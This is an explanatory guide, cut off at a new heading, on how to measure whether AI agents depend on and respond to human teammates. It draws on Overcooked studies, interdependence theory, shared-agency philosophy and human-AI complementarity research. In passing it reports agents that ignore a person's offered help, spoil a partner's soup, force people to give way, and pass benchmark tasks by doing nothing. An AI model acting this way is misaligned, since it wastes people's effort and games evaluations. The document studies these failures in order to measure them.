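# How to measure whether an AI agent depends on and responds to its human collaborators

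## Why a high team score does not show that an agent works with people

Researchers in human-AI teaming, who study people and artificial agents that share a task, usually grade a team by a single score that the person and the agent earn together. This score measures what the team got done, but other measurements are needed to tell whether the agent's behaviour depended on the person at all. For example, much of the research uses Overcooked, a cooking game in which two cooks can do well while hardly interacting.

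### Two ways to fill a pot

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the research version of the game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery gives both cooks 20 points, and they deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. At every step a cook moves in one of four directions, stays put, or "interacts" with whatever is in front of it, for instance by setting an onion on a counter.

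*Who Is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) argues that similar scores can come from very different amounts of cooperation, and reports finding such cases by counting hand-offs. Its example is a kitchen named Counter Circuit, where a counter separates the onions from the pots. One cook can set onions on the counter while the other picks them up, fills a pot and serves. Or each cook can carry onions the long way round and make whole soups alone. Six soups are worth 120 points either way. Passing is faster if both cooks take part, but it fails if one sets out onions and the other never collects them.

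A cook working alone can score quite well. When Carroll and colleagues cleaned their recordings of people playing together, they removed pairs who scored below roughly what one person could manage alone. For Counter Circuit, the cutoff was 180 points, or nine soups, in games of about 1,200 steps.

### How the agents learn

An agent, in this setting, is a program that takes in the state of the kitchen and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that links the two. The usual mathematical description of the whole situation is a two-player Markov game. It has a set of states S, a set of actions for each player (A₁ and A₂), a transition function T that gives the next state from the current state and both actions, and a reward function R. In the fully cooperative version both players receive the same reward, the shared task reward, and training searches for policies that make this quantity large:

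E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sᵗ, a₁ᵗ, a₂ᵗ) ]

This is the expected sum of all future rewards, with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Overcooked, R is 20 when a cook serves a soup, no matter who made it, and 0 otherwise. Early in training, Carroll and colleagues also gave their agents small bonuses for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while soup was cooking and lifting soup out of the pot, but none for setting an onion down for the other cook.

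The simplest way to train such an agent is self-play, where it practises with a copy of itself. In Carroll and colleagues' tests, self-play agents scored very well with their copies but much worse with a model of human play. Later researchers therefore turned to zero-shot cooperation agents, which are trained to work with partners they have never met. Biswas and colleagues describe the common method, which is to produce a varied population of partners by self-play and then train one agent with them. Both stages use shared task reward for training, and that reward is then the main measure of success.

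Carroll and colleagues used reward as "a proxy for coordination ability" because they held that a team needs good coordination to score highly in Overcooked. Researchers still use reward this way. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compares six training methods by the average reward agents earn in the game when paired with other agents, human models and 73 people, though the researchers also asked those people about their experience.

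Evidence from other games casts doubt on the idea that a high team score shows an agent works with others. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) cites a result from a StarCraft benchmark for teams of agents. In many of its scenarios, a policy that sees only the time step, not allies or enemies, still wins some of its battles.

### Required and optional cooperation

A team's score shows less about cooperation if one party could have earned it alone. *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-Agent Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2016) defines a problem as having required cooperation if the agents can solve it together but no single agent can solve it. In any other solvable problem, cooperation is optional ("non-required" in some papers), and extra agents can only make the work more efficient.

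Zhang and colleagues give the example of two burglars stealing a diamond. When one of them picks up the diamond in room 1, the door locks, and the switch that reopens it is in room 2. A lone burglar would be stuck inside, but a second one in room 2 can press the switch. The two burglars have identical abilities, so the need for a partner comes entirely from the layout of the task. Small cases like this are easy to judge, but Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a problem requires cooperation is, in general, as hard as planning itself. They also found that most of the problem families in a 2015 multi-agent planning competition needed several agents only for efficiency.

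Only some kitchens in Overcooked require the cooks to work together. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish without the other, so every delivery shows that both contributed. In Counter Circuit, one cook can make and serve a dish alone, so a delivery doesn't show whether the other helped.

Even when a task requires cooperation, the score has to give credit only when the team completes the whole task. Molinghen and colleagues ran five learning algorithms in a grid world where one agent must stand in a laser beam to let a teammate pass. The whole team got out in up to 79% of runs on unseen layouts that the agents could finish without such help, but in at most 0.4% on layouts certified to require it. On the layouts that required help, an average of up to 29% of agents still reached an exit, so a metric that credits each exit would have shown progress even though the agents almost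 never cooperated successfully.

### Why training can settle on solo cooking

An agent that maximises reward may not learn to pass onions even if passing is faster. One explanation is the shadowed equilibrium problem. An equilibrium here is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. A good equilibrium is "shadowed" when a player who tries for it without the partner does worse than the worst result of a lone deviation from some poorer pair of policies.

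*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) illustrates this with the climbing game. Two agents each choose a, b or c, and both receive the number in the cell for their pair of choices.

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

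The best outcome is 11, when both play a. But suppose the partner is still exploring and picks at random. Then a is worth (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 on average, b is worth −5.67 and c is worth 1.67. The agent learns to avoid a because it has the lowest average, even though it could lead to the best outcome. Fulda and Ventura (2007), in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, attribute the problem to the agent crediting the reward to its own action alone, when the reward comes from both players' actions. This error is most likely to cause harm where failed attempts at coordination are penalized. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, lists a closely related failure, in which noisy independent learners settle on the less risky equilibrium instead of the one with the higher reward.

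The same reasoning applies to passing onions. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) uses a payoff of 10 if both agents take the cooperative action, 5 if both take the ordinary one, and 1 if they mismatch. In the kitchen, the cooperative actions would be passing and collecting, and the ordinary action would be cooking alone. If the partner collects with probability p and otherwise cooks alone, passing earns 1 + 9p on average and cooking alone earns 5 − 4p. Passing earns more only if p is above 4/13, about 31%. A partner who chose between the two by coin toss would collect often enough. A beginner in a real kitchen would not, because collecting an onion and getting it into a pot takes a series of correct moves. Once both cooks have learned to work alone, a cook who tries passing earns 1 instead of 5.

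Biswas and colleagues think this mechanism is why zero-shot cooperation agents tend to work alone. That is plausible, but their experiments do not isolate it as the cause. The survey by Matignon and colleagues covers learners that cannot observe each other's actions, whereas Overcooked agents see the whole kitchen.

There is also evidence that self-play often produces the opposite habit. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents by self-play in 3,200 kitchens. They found that 74.9% of the teams specialised, with each agent doing mostly different steps of the recipe. Some specialised even where two independent cooks should have been faster. The figure describes the best of five training runs in each kitchen, so ordinary runs may differ, but it shows that shared reward does not always lead to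 solo cooking. However, an agent that specialises when paired with a copy of itself can still adapt poorly to a person.

### When the person covers for the agent

Sometimes an agent's unresponsiveness is easy to see. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an agent has trained with partners who only made onion soup. When a person sets out to cook tomato soup, which takes extra moves, the agent spoils it by adding onions.

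More often people adjust, and the score recovers. Carroll and colleagues observed that in a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents acted as if traffic would flow in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a cramped kitchen, the agents kept to one route to the serving area even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to stay clear. Carroll and colleagues suspect that self-play agents did less badly with their 60 human participants than with the simulated human because the participants could adapt and the simulated human could not. If they are right, testing with real people can make an inflexible agent look better than testing with a crude simulated human does.

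People may not notice that they are the ones adapting to the agent. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes an agent that always went round the kitchen counterclockwise. Its human partners easily adapted by going the other way. The study concludes that the agent's predictability misled them when they rated its contribution and teamwork.

The division of work can also shift without showing up in the team's score. In a human-AI experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people made a growing share of the deliveries over successive games while the team's performance stayed level.

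### Result, division of work, responsiveness and dependence

These cases involve four properties of a team that are easy to confuse. A good result is a high score. A fair division of work means that each party does a reasonable share. Responsiveness is how much the agent's behaviour changes when the person's behaviour or message changes. Mutual dependence, or interdependence, means that what each party can do or achieve depends on the other's actions. The teams in the five invented kitchens below all get the same result, six soups delivered for 120 points.

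| What happens | Division of work | Does the agent respond to the person? | Do the soups need both cooks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cook makes three soups and disregards the other | Even | No | No |
| The agent makes all six while the person stands idle | All on the agent | No | No |
| The agent sets out onions at fixed intervals, and the person cooks and serves them | Shared | No | Yes |
| The agent uses whichever pot the person leaves free, and each makes three soups | Even | Yes | No |
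| The agent passes onions when the person waits by the pot, and fetches dishes when the person goes for onions | Shared | Yes | Yes |

The third kitchen is the easiest to misjudge. The person and the agent depend on each other, because the person needs the agent's onions and those onions earn nothing until the person cooks them. But the agent would keep setting out onions the same way if the person left. This team would score highly on a count of hand-offs, and only a test that varied the person's behaviour would show that the agent doesn't respond to it. In the fourth kitchen, the agent constantly adapts to the person, but the count of hand-offs would be zero.

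In the second kitchen, the agent may be bypassing the idle person, which means completing the task without using available human input, actions or offers of cooperation. It is bypassing them if they tried to help and got no reaction, but not if they chose to sit the game out.

### When working alone is the efficient choice

Low dependence is not a fault in itself. Mieczkowski and colleagues compare cooks in a fine restaurant, who each handle one part of a meal, with fry cooks who each do everything side by side. To predict which arrangement suits a kitchen they adapt Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much faster a job runs when several processors share it. For two cooks the expected speed-up from working in parallel is

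S = 1 / Σᵢ (fᵢ / sᵢ)

where fᵢ is the fraction of the total time that step i takes, and sᵢ is 2 if both cooks can do that step at once and 1 if there is room for only one. When every step has room for two, S is 2 and independent cooks lose nothing. When half the time goes on steps with room for one, S falls to 1.33, and splitting up the recipe starts to look better. The formula ignores the cost of getting in each other's way, and it assumes equally able cooks. Even so, it predicted behaviour fairly well. In a controlled set of small kitchens, the higher the predicted speed-up, the less the agents specialised (a correlation of −0.67).

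A low reading on a measure of cooperation can mean either that the team had no need to cooperate or that it failed to, as Molinghen and colleagues point out. Two cooks who never touch each other's onions may have found the best plan for an open kitchen with two pots. But in Counter Circuit, an agent that ignores the onions a person keeps setting on the counter wastes that person's effort. To tell these situations apart, an evaluator has to work out what each party stood to gain from the other's actions.

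## Decide which kind of dependence to measure

Interdependence theory, from social psychology, includes a method for working out what two people stand to gain or lose from each other's actions. John Thibaut and Harold Kelley introduced the theory in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959) and formalised it in *Interpersonal Relations* (1978). They had couples, friends and other human groups in mind, but the arithmetic works for any two parties that each have a choice of actions.

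### The outcome matrix

Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, explains the method with two partners and a dirty apartment. Each partner can clean or do something else, and each rates how satisfied they would be with each of the four possible combinations. One partner's ratings are +3 if both clean, −6 if he cleans alone, +8 if the other partner cleans alone and −1 if neither does. These four numbers are his half of the outcome matrix.

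Kelley and Thibaut divided the variation in such a matrix into three kinds of control. A party's action determines the row and the partner's action determines the column. The outcomes are a and b in the top row, and c and d in the bottom row.

- Actor control is (a + b)/2 − (c + d)/2, the average difference that the party's own action makes to its outcome.
- Partner control is (a + c)/2 − (b + d)/2, the average difference that the partner's action makes.
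- Joint control is (a + d)/2 − (b + c)/2, the difference that the combination of the two actions makes.

Kelley and Thibaut called these reflexive control, fate control and behavior control. The sign shows only which action or combination gives the better outcome. For the partner in the apartment, actor control is −5, partner control is +9 and joint control is 0. He would rather not clean, he cares even more that the other partner cleans, and the combination makes no further difference to him.

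### A kitchen worked through

In a hypothetical kitchen, an agent and a person receive the same score. The agent can work alone or hand over onions, and the person can work alone or cooperate by collecting them.

| | Person works alone | Person cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works alone | 10 | 10 |
| Agent hands over | 0 | 12 |

The agent averages 10 when it works alone and 6 when it hands over, so actor control is 4, in favour of working alone. It averages 5 when the person works alone and 11 when the person cooperates, so partner control is 6. It averages 11 when the two choices match and 5 when they don't, so joint control is also 6.

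On these figures, the person's choice affects the agent's result more than the agent's own choice does. Yet an agent that always works alone gets 10 whatever the person does. The partner control of 6 is an average over the two rows. When the agent works alone (top row), the person's choice changes the score by 0, which is partner control minus joint control. When the agent hands over (bottom row), it changes the score by 12, which is partner control plus joint control. If the agent hands over with probability q, the person's choice changes the expected score by 12q, so the agent's dependence on the person can range from 0 if it never hands over to 12 if it always does.

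The 12 points reflect structural interdependence, which is a property of the task. Behavioural interdependence appears in what the parties do, and it can be zero even in this kitchen. An evaluator therefore cannot learn anything about the agent by analysing only the payoffs.

Responsiveness is a further matter. Suppose the agent can see what the person is doing before it acts, and compare three policies.

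| Agent's policy | Score if the person works alone | Score if the person cooperates | Difference the person makes to the score | Does the agent's action change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work alone | 10 | 10 | 0 | No |
| Always hand over | 0 | 12 | 12 | No |
| Hand over only if the person cooperates | 10 | 12 | 2 | Yes |

The agent that always hands over depends on the person but doesn't respond to them, like the agent that set out onions at fixed intervals. The only responsive agent of the three scores best, but the person changes its score by just 2 points. An evaluator who treated the change in score as a sign of responsiveness would rank the agent that always hands over as the most responsive.

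The responsive policy also depends on timing. If both parties have to choose at once, the agent can only guess, and handing over scores higher on average than working alone only if the person cooperates more than 10 times in 12, about 83% of the time. Kelley and Thibaut described how people solve this problem when one partner announces that they are going to clean, which changes the choice the other one faces. In the kitchen, a person who visibly waits at the counter for onions leaves the agent with a choice between 10 and 12. If the agent still works alone, it gives up 2 points, and uncertainty about the person doesn't explain why.

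### What the agent could get without the person

Partner control is a weak measure of dependence in one respect: it gives every cell the same weight, including the 0, where a competent pair would rarely end up. Suppose a missed hand-off does little harm, so that the 0 becomes an 8. Partner control and joint control both drop from 6 to 2, and actor control drops from 4 to 0, but the best score is still 12 from working together and 10 from working alone. Much of the original 6 therefore reflected how badly a hand-off can fail.

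Thibaut and Kelley also used the comparison level for alternatives, which is the lowest outcome a person will accept from a relationship, given what they could get elsewhere. Someone with good alternatives depends less on the relationship. The agent can earn 10 points by working alone, so losing a cooperative partner would reduce its score by only 2 points. This figure is worth reporting next to the control figures.

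### Whose interests, and how closely they agree

Kelley and Thibaut sorted situations by how much each party depends on the other, whether the dependence is mutual, whether it rests on partner control or joint control, and how far the two parties' interests correspond. *An Atlas of Interpersonal Situations* (2003) later added timing and the information each party has about the other.

They measured correspondence with an index. If A, P and J stand for actor, partner and joint control, and the subscripts for the two parties, it is

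IC = 2(A₁P₂ + P₁A₂ + J₁J₂) / (A₁² + P₂² + P₁² + A₂² + J₁² + J₂²)

The index runs from +1, when whatever helps one party helps the other equally, to −1, when their interests are exactly opposed. The couple in the apartment have an index of +0.16, so their interests are only weakly aligned.

With a shared task reward, the index is +1 unless nothing either party does affects the reward, in which case it is undefined. Both parties have the same four numbers, so A₁ equals P₂, P₁ equals A₂ and J₁ equals J₂, and the fraction reduces to 1. By choosing a shared reward, the task designer has already given the parties a common interest, at least formally.

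But the person's interests include more than the score. Suppose we subtract 4 points for the person's effort and annoyance in setting up to collect onions that never come. The person's outcome in the top right cell is then 6, while the agent's is still 10. The index falls only to 0.93, so their interests still appear almost perfectly aligned. Yet if the person cooperates, the agent's choice now changes the person's outcome by 6 points (12 against 6), while nothing the person does affects the outcome of an agent that always works alone. The team's score doesn't reflect this one-sided dependence, which is a good reason to fill in the person's half of the matrix by asking them, as Borden did with 32 couples, instead of copying the score into it.

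Asking people also has limits. *Fostering Attachment Security*, which applies the theory to couples, lists six features of interdependent situations and reports that all of them except coordination describe how people perceive everyday interactions. If this also holds for work with agents, people may be good at judging whether their interests agree with the agent's but worse at judging how much they and the agent need to coordinate their actions.

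### Does the theory fit an agent?

The numbers so far describe the situation, but Kelley and Thibaut also had a theory of how people respond to it. The given matrix contains the outcomes that follow from the circumstances and each person's own needs and skills. The effective matrix contains the outcomes as people weigh them when they act, after considering their partner and the future. In Borden's example, a partner who dislikes cleaning minds it less after realising that it will please the other. The index of correspondence rises from 0.16 to 0.61, and they will probably clean together.

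People can revise the given matrix by trying to maximise the other's outcomes or the joint total, by making the difference between the two people's outcomes as small or as large as possible, or by taking turns over successive occasions. With a shared reward, most of these revisions have no effect, because the other's outcome is the same as one's own, the joint total is double that, and the difference is always zero. A considerate agent and a selfish one would therefore make the same choices. Kelley thought that people discover each other's dispositions when one of them goes out of their way to accommodate the other. The same should hold for tests of agents, so to find out whether an agent gives any weight to the person's interests, an evaluator needs a task in which those interests and the agent's reward diverge.

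There are good reasons to doubt that a theory of this kind applies to agents at all. An agent's "outcome" is a training signal that usually shapes the policy during training and is absent afterwards, so nothing obviously corresponds to the satisfaction that Borden's couples rated. The comparison level for alternatives assumes a party that could leave, and a cooking agent cannot. The effective matrix assumes a party that notices its partner's feelings and reconsiders. Even for people, Borden questioned whether the step from the given to the effective matrix is a real mental process or only a helpful way of thinking, although Kelley held that it was real. The theory fits language-model agents even less well, because their training may never have included a reward for the task.

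But one can write down the matrix without assuming anything about psychology. Kelley described it as simply a logical way to show how outcomes depend on two people's actions. The handbook chapter *Interdependence theory* also treats the structure of a situation as the setting in which motives become active, which implies that one can describe the setting first. The distinction between given and effective matrices also has a rough counterpart in training. An agent that trained in this kitchen with partners who cooperated half the time would have learned to work alone, because that earns 10 points and handing over earns an average of 6. If it is then paired with a person who always cooperates, handing over earns more (12 points against 10), but the agent's behaviour still reflects the old averages.

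That comparison is useful as long as nobody takes it as evidence of a motive, since the agent hasn't weighed up its new partner and decided against cooperating. It makes sense to keep the theory's account of situations and use the score as the agent's outcome in calculations, but to apply the theory's account of motives only to the humans on the team.

### Dependence as a lack of capacity

Engineers who design robots for human teams can define dependence without considering motives. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) quote Thibaut and Kelley's description of interdependence but find it too narrow, because it covers only how one party's behaviour affects the other's outcomes. They start from capacity, the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a party needs to do an activity competently by itself. A party that lacks some of these is dependent. They define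 interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that the parties rely on to manage their dependencies in a joint activity.

Some of these dependencies are required ("hard"), because the activity can't go ahead without help. Others are opportunistic ("soft"), because help would only make the work faster, more reliable or more robust. Soft dependencies include warning a colleague to watch their step or mentioning that one is running late. Johnson and colleagues suggest that handling these well is often what separates great teams from good ones, though this is an observation, not a measured result. In the kitchen above, both parties can cook alone, so all of the dependence is soft and a test of required cooperation alone would not detect it.

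They find the dependencies by breaking a task into steps and listing the capacities each step needs. For each step, they rate how well one party could perform it (reliably, fairly reliably, partly or not at all) and what another party could add (necessary help, better reliability, more efficiency or nothing). Then they swap the roles and rate again. This analysis works step by step, whereas Zhang and colleagues' definition of required cooperation classifies a whole problem. It also covers help with perceiving and deciding as well as with physical work. Before testing, an evaluator can use it to list every point where the person or the agent could usefully help the other.

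A relationship of this kind places three demands on the design:

- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the task.
- **Predictability:** each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on when planning.
- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a timely warning.

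These also help to diagnose an unresponsive agent. If the agent had no way to perceive what the person did, the interface is at fault and the test provides little evidence about the agent's policy. An agent can also be predictable without being directable. People could easily predict the agent that always went round the kitchen counterclockwise, but that did not mean they could get it to go the other way.

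Johnson and colleagues tried the method in a 2013 competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran for simulated humanoid robots. In one task a robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve while an operator watched remotely. The team first automated the grasping and lifting with a script, a recorded sequence of actions. The script often failed because the robot couldn't check its own grasp and the operator had no chance to check it either. Playing the script one step at a time showed the operator the next action, but any failure still meant starting again. Finally the team let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. In five runs of the hose task they used 50 scripts, and only half ran without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time.

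The team came first of the 26 that qualified, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The result doesn't prove that its method helped, because the teams differed in much else, including the software that kept their robots upright. The winning team's operators gave 99% of their arm commands through a virtual arm on the screen and only 1% by controlling individual joints, but by the team's account, three of the five runs would have failed without that 1%. Collaborators can depend on a channel they rarely use, so counting how often they interact is a poor way to measure how much the interaction matters.

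### Acting together

Philosophers of action have studied the different problem of what makes two people's actions a joint activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts John Searle's example of people scattered around a park who run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. In another version, the same people make the same movements, but as dancers performing a piece. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle attributed the difference to their intentions.

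A recording of the movements could not distinguish the two groups, but an intervention might. If one person in each group fell, the other dancers would probably adapt the performance, while most of the other picnickers would keep running.

Michael Bratman's account is a better guide to what to look for. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists the three features that Bratman's 1992 paper requires for shared cooperative activity: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity, and commitment to mutual support. Bratman also requires the parties to intend that their detailed plans mesh. For example, if two people both intend to paint the house, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, they don't share that intention (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

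Mutual responsiveness is necessary on this account but not sufficient, because the responsiveness also has to track the joint activity. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, borrows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's example of strangers on a crowded sidewalk, who constantly adjust to one another to avoid collisions but aren't walking together. A measure that counts any change in the agent's behaviour would treat an agent that steps out of a person's way in the kitchen, as a stranger would, the same as one that fetches dishes for the soup because the person is filling the pot. An evaluator therefore also needs to record whether the change served the shared task.

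Bratman's other conditions suggest more tests. If two people intend to travel together and one needs help with the luggage, the other has reason to help. To test for this kind of support, an evaluator could block the person's route to the pot and see whether the agent helps, even when that interrupts its own work. To test whether their plans mesh, the person can switch to another recipe and the evaluator can see whether the agent adjusts. The agent that put onions in a person's tomato soup would fail this test. Bratman also expects each party's intention to last only as long as the other's does, other things being equal. An agent that keeps cooking after the person leaves the game doesn't meet this condition, but that isn't a fault, because someone should still finish the soup.

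Whether any of this applies to an AI agent is debatable, because the agent may have no intentions. Bratman explains acting together in terms of intentions and plans, subject to norms of consistency. But he offers these as sufficient conditions and allows that other psychological mechanisms could serve the same function. An evaluator can therefore test whether the agent adjusts to its collaborators, meshes its actions with theirs and helps them, and leave open what produces this behavior. An agent that passes has behaved as a cooperative partner would, but this doesn't show that it shares an intention with anyone.

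Cooperative intentions would not be evidence of dependence. On Searle's view, someone can sincerely intend that "we" push a stalled car even if the other person is only stretching against it. Similarly, an agent can use "we" throughout its messages while nothing it does depends on its partner.

The table below pairs each construct with something an evaluator can observe. The task interdependence scales in the last row are questionnaires in which team members report how much their work depends on one another's.

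| Construct | Observable quantity | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Structural interdependence | Partner and joint control, calculated from the score for each combination of actions | A costly failure can inflate it, and it describes the task, not the agent |
| Value of the partner | Best score together minus best score alone | It shows what cooperation could add, even if the agent never cooperates |
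| Mutuality | The same quantities for each party, with the person's outcomes taken from the person's own ratings | A shared score hides wasted effort |
| Correspondence of interests | Index of correspondence between the two parties' outcomes | It is +1 by design when both receive the same reward |
| Required dependency | Whether a party can complete a given step without help | It misses help that is useful but optional |
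| Opportunistic dependency | Time saved or errors avoided on a step when the other party helps | Rare help can matter more than frequent help |
| Behavioural interdependence | Actions by one party that enable an action by the other and contribute to the result | An agent can hand things over on a fixed schedule |
| Responsiveness | Change in the agent's actions when the person acts differently in the same situation | Avoiding collisions counts as a response |
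| Observability | Whether information about each party's actions reaches the other | Information can arrive and have no effect |
| Predictability | How accurately each party forecasts the other's next action | A rigid agent scores well |
| Directability | Share of requests or signals that change what the other party does | An agent can follow requests that harm the task |
| Meshing plans | Conflicting actions after the person switches to another workable plan | Plans can mesh by luck if the test never changes them |
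| Mutual support | Help given when the other party runs into difficulty | The help may be part of the agent's routine |
| Bypassing | Share of usable offers of help that the agent leaves unused | Ignoring an offer can be the efficient choice |
| Perceived interdependence | Ratings on task interdependence scales | People may not notice how much they have adapted |

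## Set up tasks, partners and baselines that let dependence show

A single recording of a person and an agent doing well together rarely shows whether either depended on the other. To find out, an evaluator has to run the same task under several conditions:

1. Run each party alone on the whole task.
2. Run the person and the agent together.
3. Keep the agent and replace the person with a partner that does nothing, acts at random or follows a script.
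4. Move the information or ability that the task needs from one party to the other, and run the team again.

### What each comparison identifies

The solo runs set the level the team has to beat, and they show whether cooperation is required or optional for these parties. Researchers sometimes skip the agent's solo run. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues note in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (2025) that studies in which teams outperform people often don't check whether the teams also outperform the AI.

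An agent that does nothing is also a useful baseline. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer with a request about a flight or a retail order. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) cites a report that an agent could pass some of the original tasks by doing nothing. Passing such a task doesn't show that the agent used what the customer told it.

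The third step is the most informative about the agent, but its results are easy to misread. In a hypothetical example, four agents each earn 120 points with a cooperative person. The evaluator then replaces the person with a partner who stands still, out of the way.

| What the agent does | With a cooperative person | With an idle partner |
|---|---|---|
| Makes all six soups itself | 120 | 120 |
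| Makes three soups while the person makes three | 120 | 60 |
| Sets out onions at fixed intervals for the person to cook | 120 | 0 |
| Passes onions if the person collects them, and otherwise cooks alone | 120 | 80 |

The first agent's score doesn't change, so the test has not shown that it uses its partner, though it still might. The agent might collect the person's onions and save some walking, but not enough to finish another soup before time runs out. It might also work harder when its partner stops and make up the difference. To rule these out, the evaluator has to look at the agent's actions as well as its score.

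A drop in the score is ambiguous too. The second agent's team loses half its points only because the person's three soups are missing, and neither cook used anything the other made. As in the earlier hand-over example, a bigger drop doesn't mean the agent is more responsive. The third agent loses the most even though it never responds to anyone, while the fourth adapts to its partner and loses less than the second.

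A random partner moves around, gets in the way and occasionally leaves an onion where the agent can use it. If the agent scores as well with this partner as with a competent one, the partner's competence made no difference to the score. A scripted partner offers the same help every time, so the evaluator knows exactly what help was available to the agent.

A language-model agent paired with an idle partner may ask a question and wait for a reply that never comes. Its score will then drop sharply, even if the answer would have changed nothing. The evaluator should tell the agent that it may go ahead without a reply.

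The fourth step tests where a team's advantage comes from. According to Hemmer and colleagues, it can come from one party having information the other lacks (information asymmetry) or being better at processing the same information (capability asymmetry). In their first experiment, an AI model estimated house prices from a table of data, and people saw its estimate along with a photograph of the house that the model didn't have. In the second, people classified images with help from one of two models, one of which had abilities more like their own. Both kinds of asymmetry helped the teams do better than either party alone.

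To test whether an agent depends on its human partner, the evaluator can give a necessary fact only to the person, so that the agent has to ask for it. If the agent succeeds without asking and the person didn't volunteer the fact, the agent either didn't need it or got it from somewhere else.

The evaluator can move abilities from the agent to the user in the same way. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telephone-support tasks in which the customer also has tools and has to act on their own device. Agents performed significantly worse on these than when they worked without a user. The comparison shows how much performance drops when an agent has to work through someone else, but not why. An agent could do badly because it ignores the customer or because it gives confusing instructions.

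### Complementarity

A team shows complementarity if its loss is below the lower of the two solo losses:

L(team) < min( L(human), L(AI) )

L is any measure of error or shortfall. If the person gets 20% of cases wrong and the agent 15%, the team has to get fewer than 15% wrong. Many researchers call this synergy, a word that has a different meaning in information theory.

This standard is strict for decisions but too easy for tasks where the team's score is just the total of what each member produces. Two cooks who can each make three soups alone will make six side by side without interacting, which is more than either makes alone. For tasks like this, the evaluator should compare the team with the sum of the two solo scores.

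Hemmer and colleagues also split the potential for improvement into two parts. Suppose a person's estimates of two house prices are off by $10,000 and $50,000, and a model's are off by $40,000 and $20,000. Each is off by $30,000 on average. A team that always chose the better estimate would be off by only $15,000 on average. That improvement is the "inherent" part, and it only requires knowing which estimate to trust for each house. Removing the remaining $15,000 is the "collaborative" part, and it would take joint estimates that are better than either party's own.

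Complementarity is the exception in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average performances in standard deviations. On average, combinations of humans and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than humans alone (g = 0.64).

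The results varied widely, and much depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example of each outcome from the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

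However, these experiments reveal little about whether an AI depends on people. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, so the AI had little chance to respond to the person. The analysis also left out tasks that one party cannot do alone, where dependence is greatest.

The average may also be low because participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first posted in 2025). The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and only 10 of the 74 had conditions in which participants found out the correct answers. Complementarity was somewhat higher with this feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (−0.17), but neither figure clearly differs from zero. The gap was wider when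 the AI explained its advice (0.3 with feedback and −0.31 without). No study varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. Even so, evaluators can easily give feedback, run enough trials for people to learn and report the later trials separately.

Solo baselines can also come from the team session itself. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical studies in which clinicians made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. The final decisions beat both solo baselines in three of the seven. A team beats the AI only if the AI errors it avoids outnumber the correct AI answers it discards. In a study of knee scans, radiologists avoided 203 AI errors but discarded 249 correct answers, and ended at 77% accuracy against the AI's 80%. In a study of colorectal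 lesions, endoscopists avoided 1,199 AI errors and discarded 424 correct answers, and the team reached 80% accuracy, against 73% for the AI and 77% for the endoscopists alone.

Campagner and colleagues' counts show that, in the four studies where the team fell short, the clinicians' main problem was holding on to their own mistakes, not deferring too much to the AI. They switched to the right answer in at most about 41% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, but kept their answer at least 84% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. These figures don't fit well with the researchers' own explanation for the failures, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

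### Tasks built so that neither party succeeds alone

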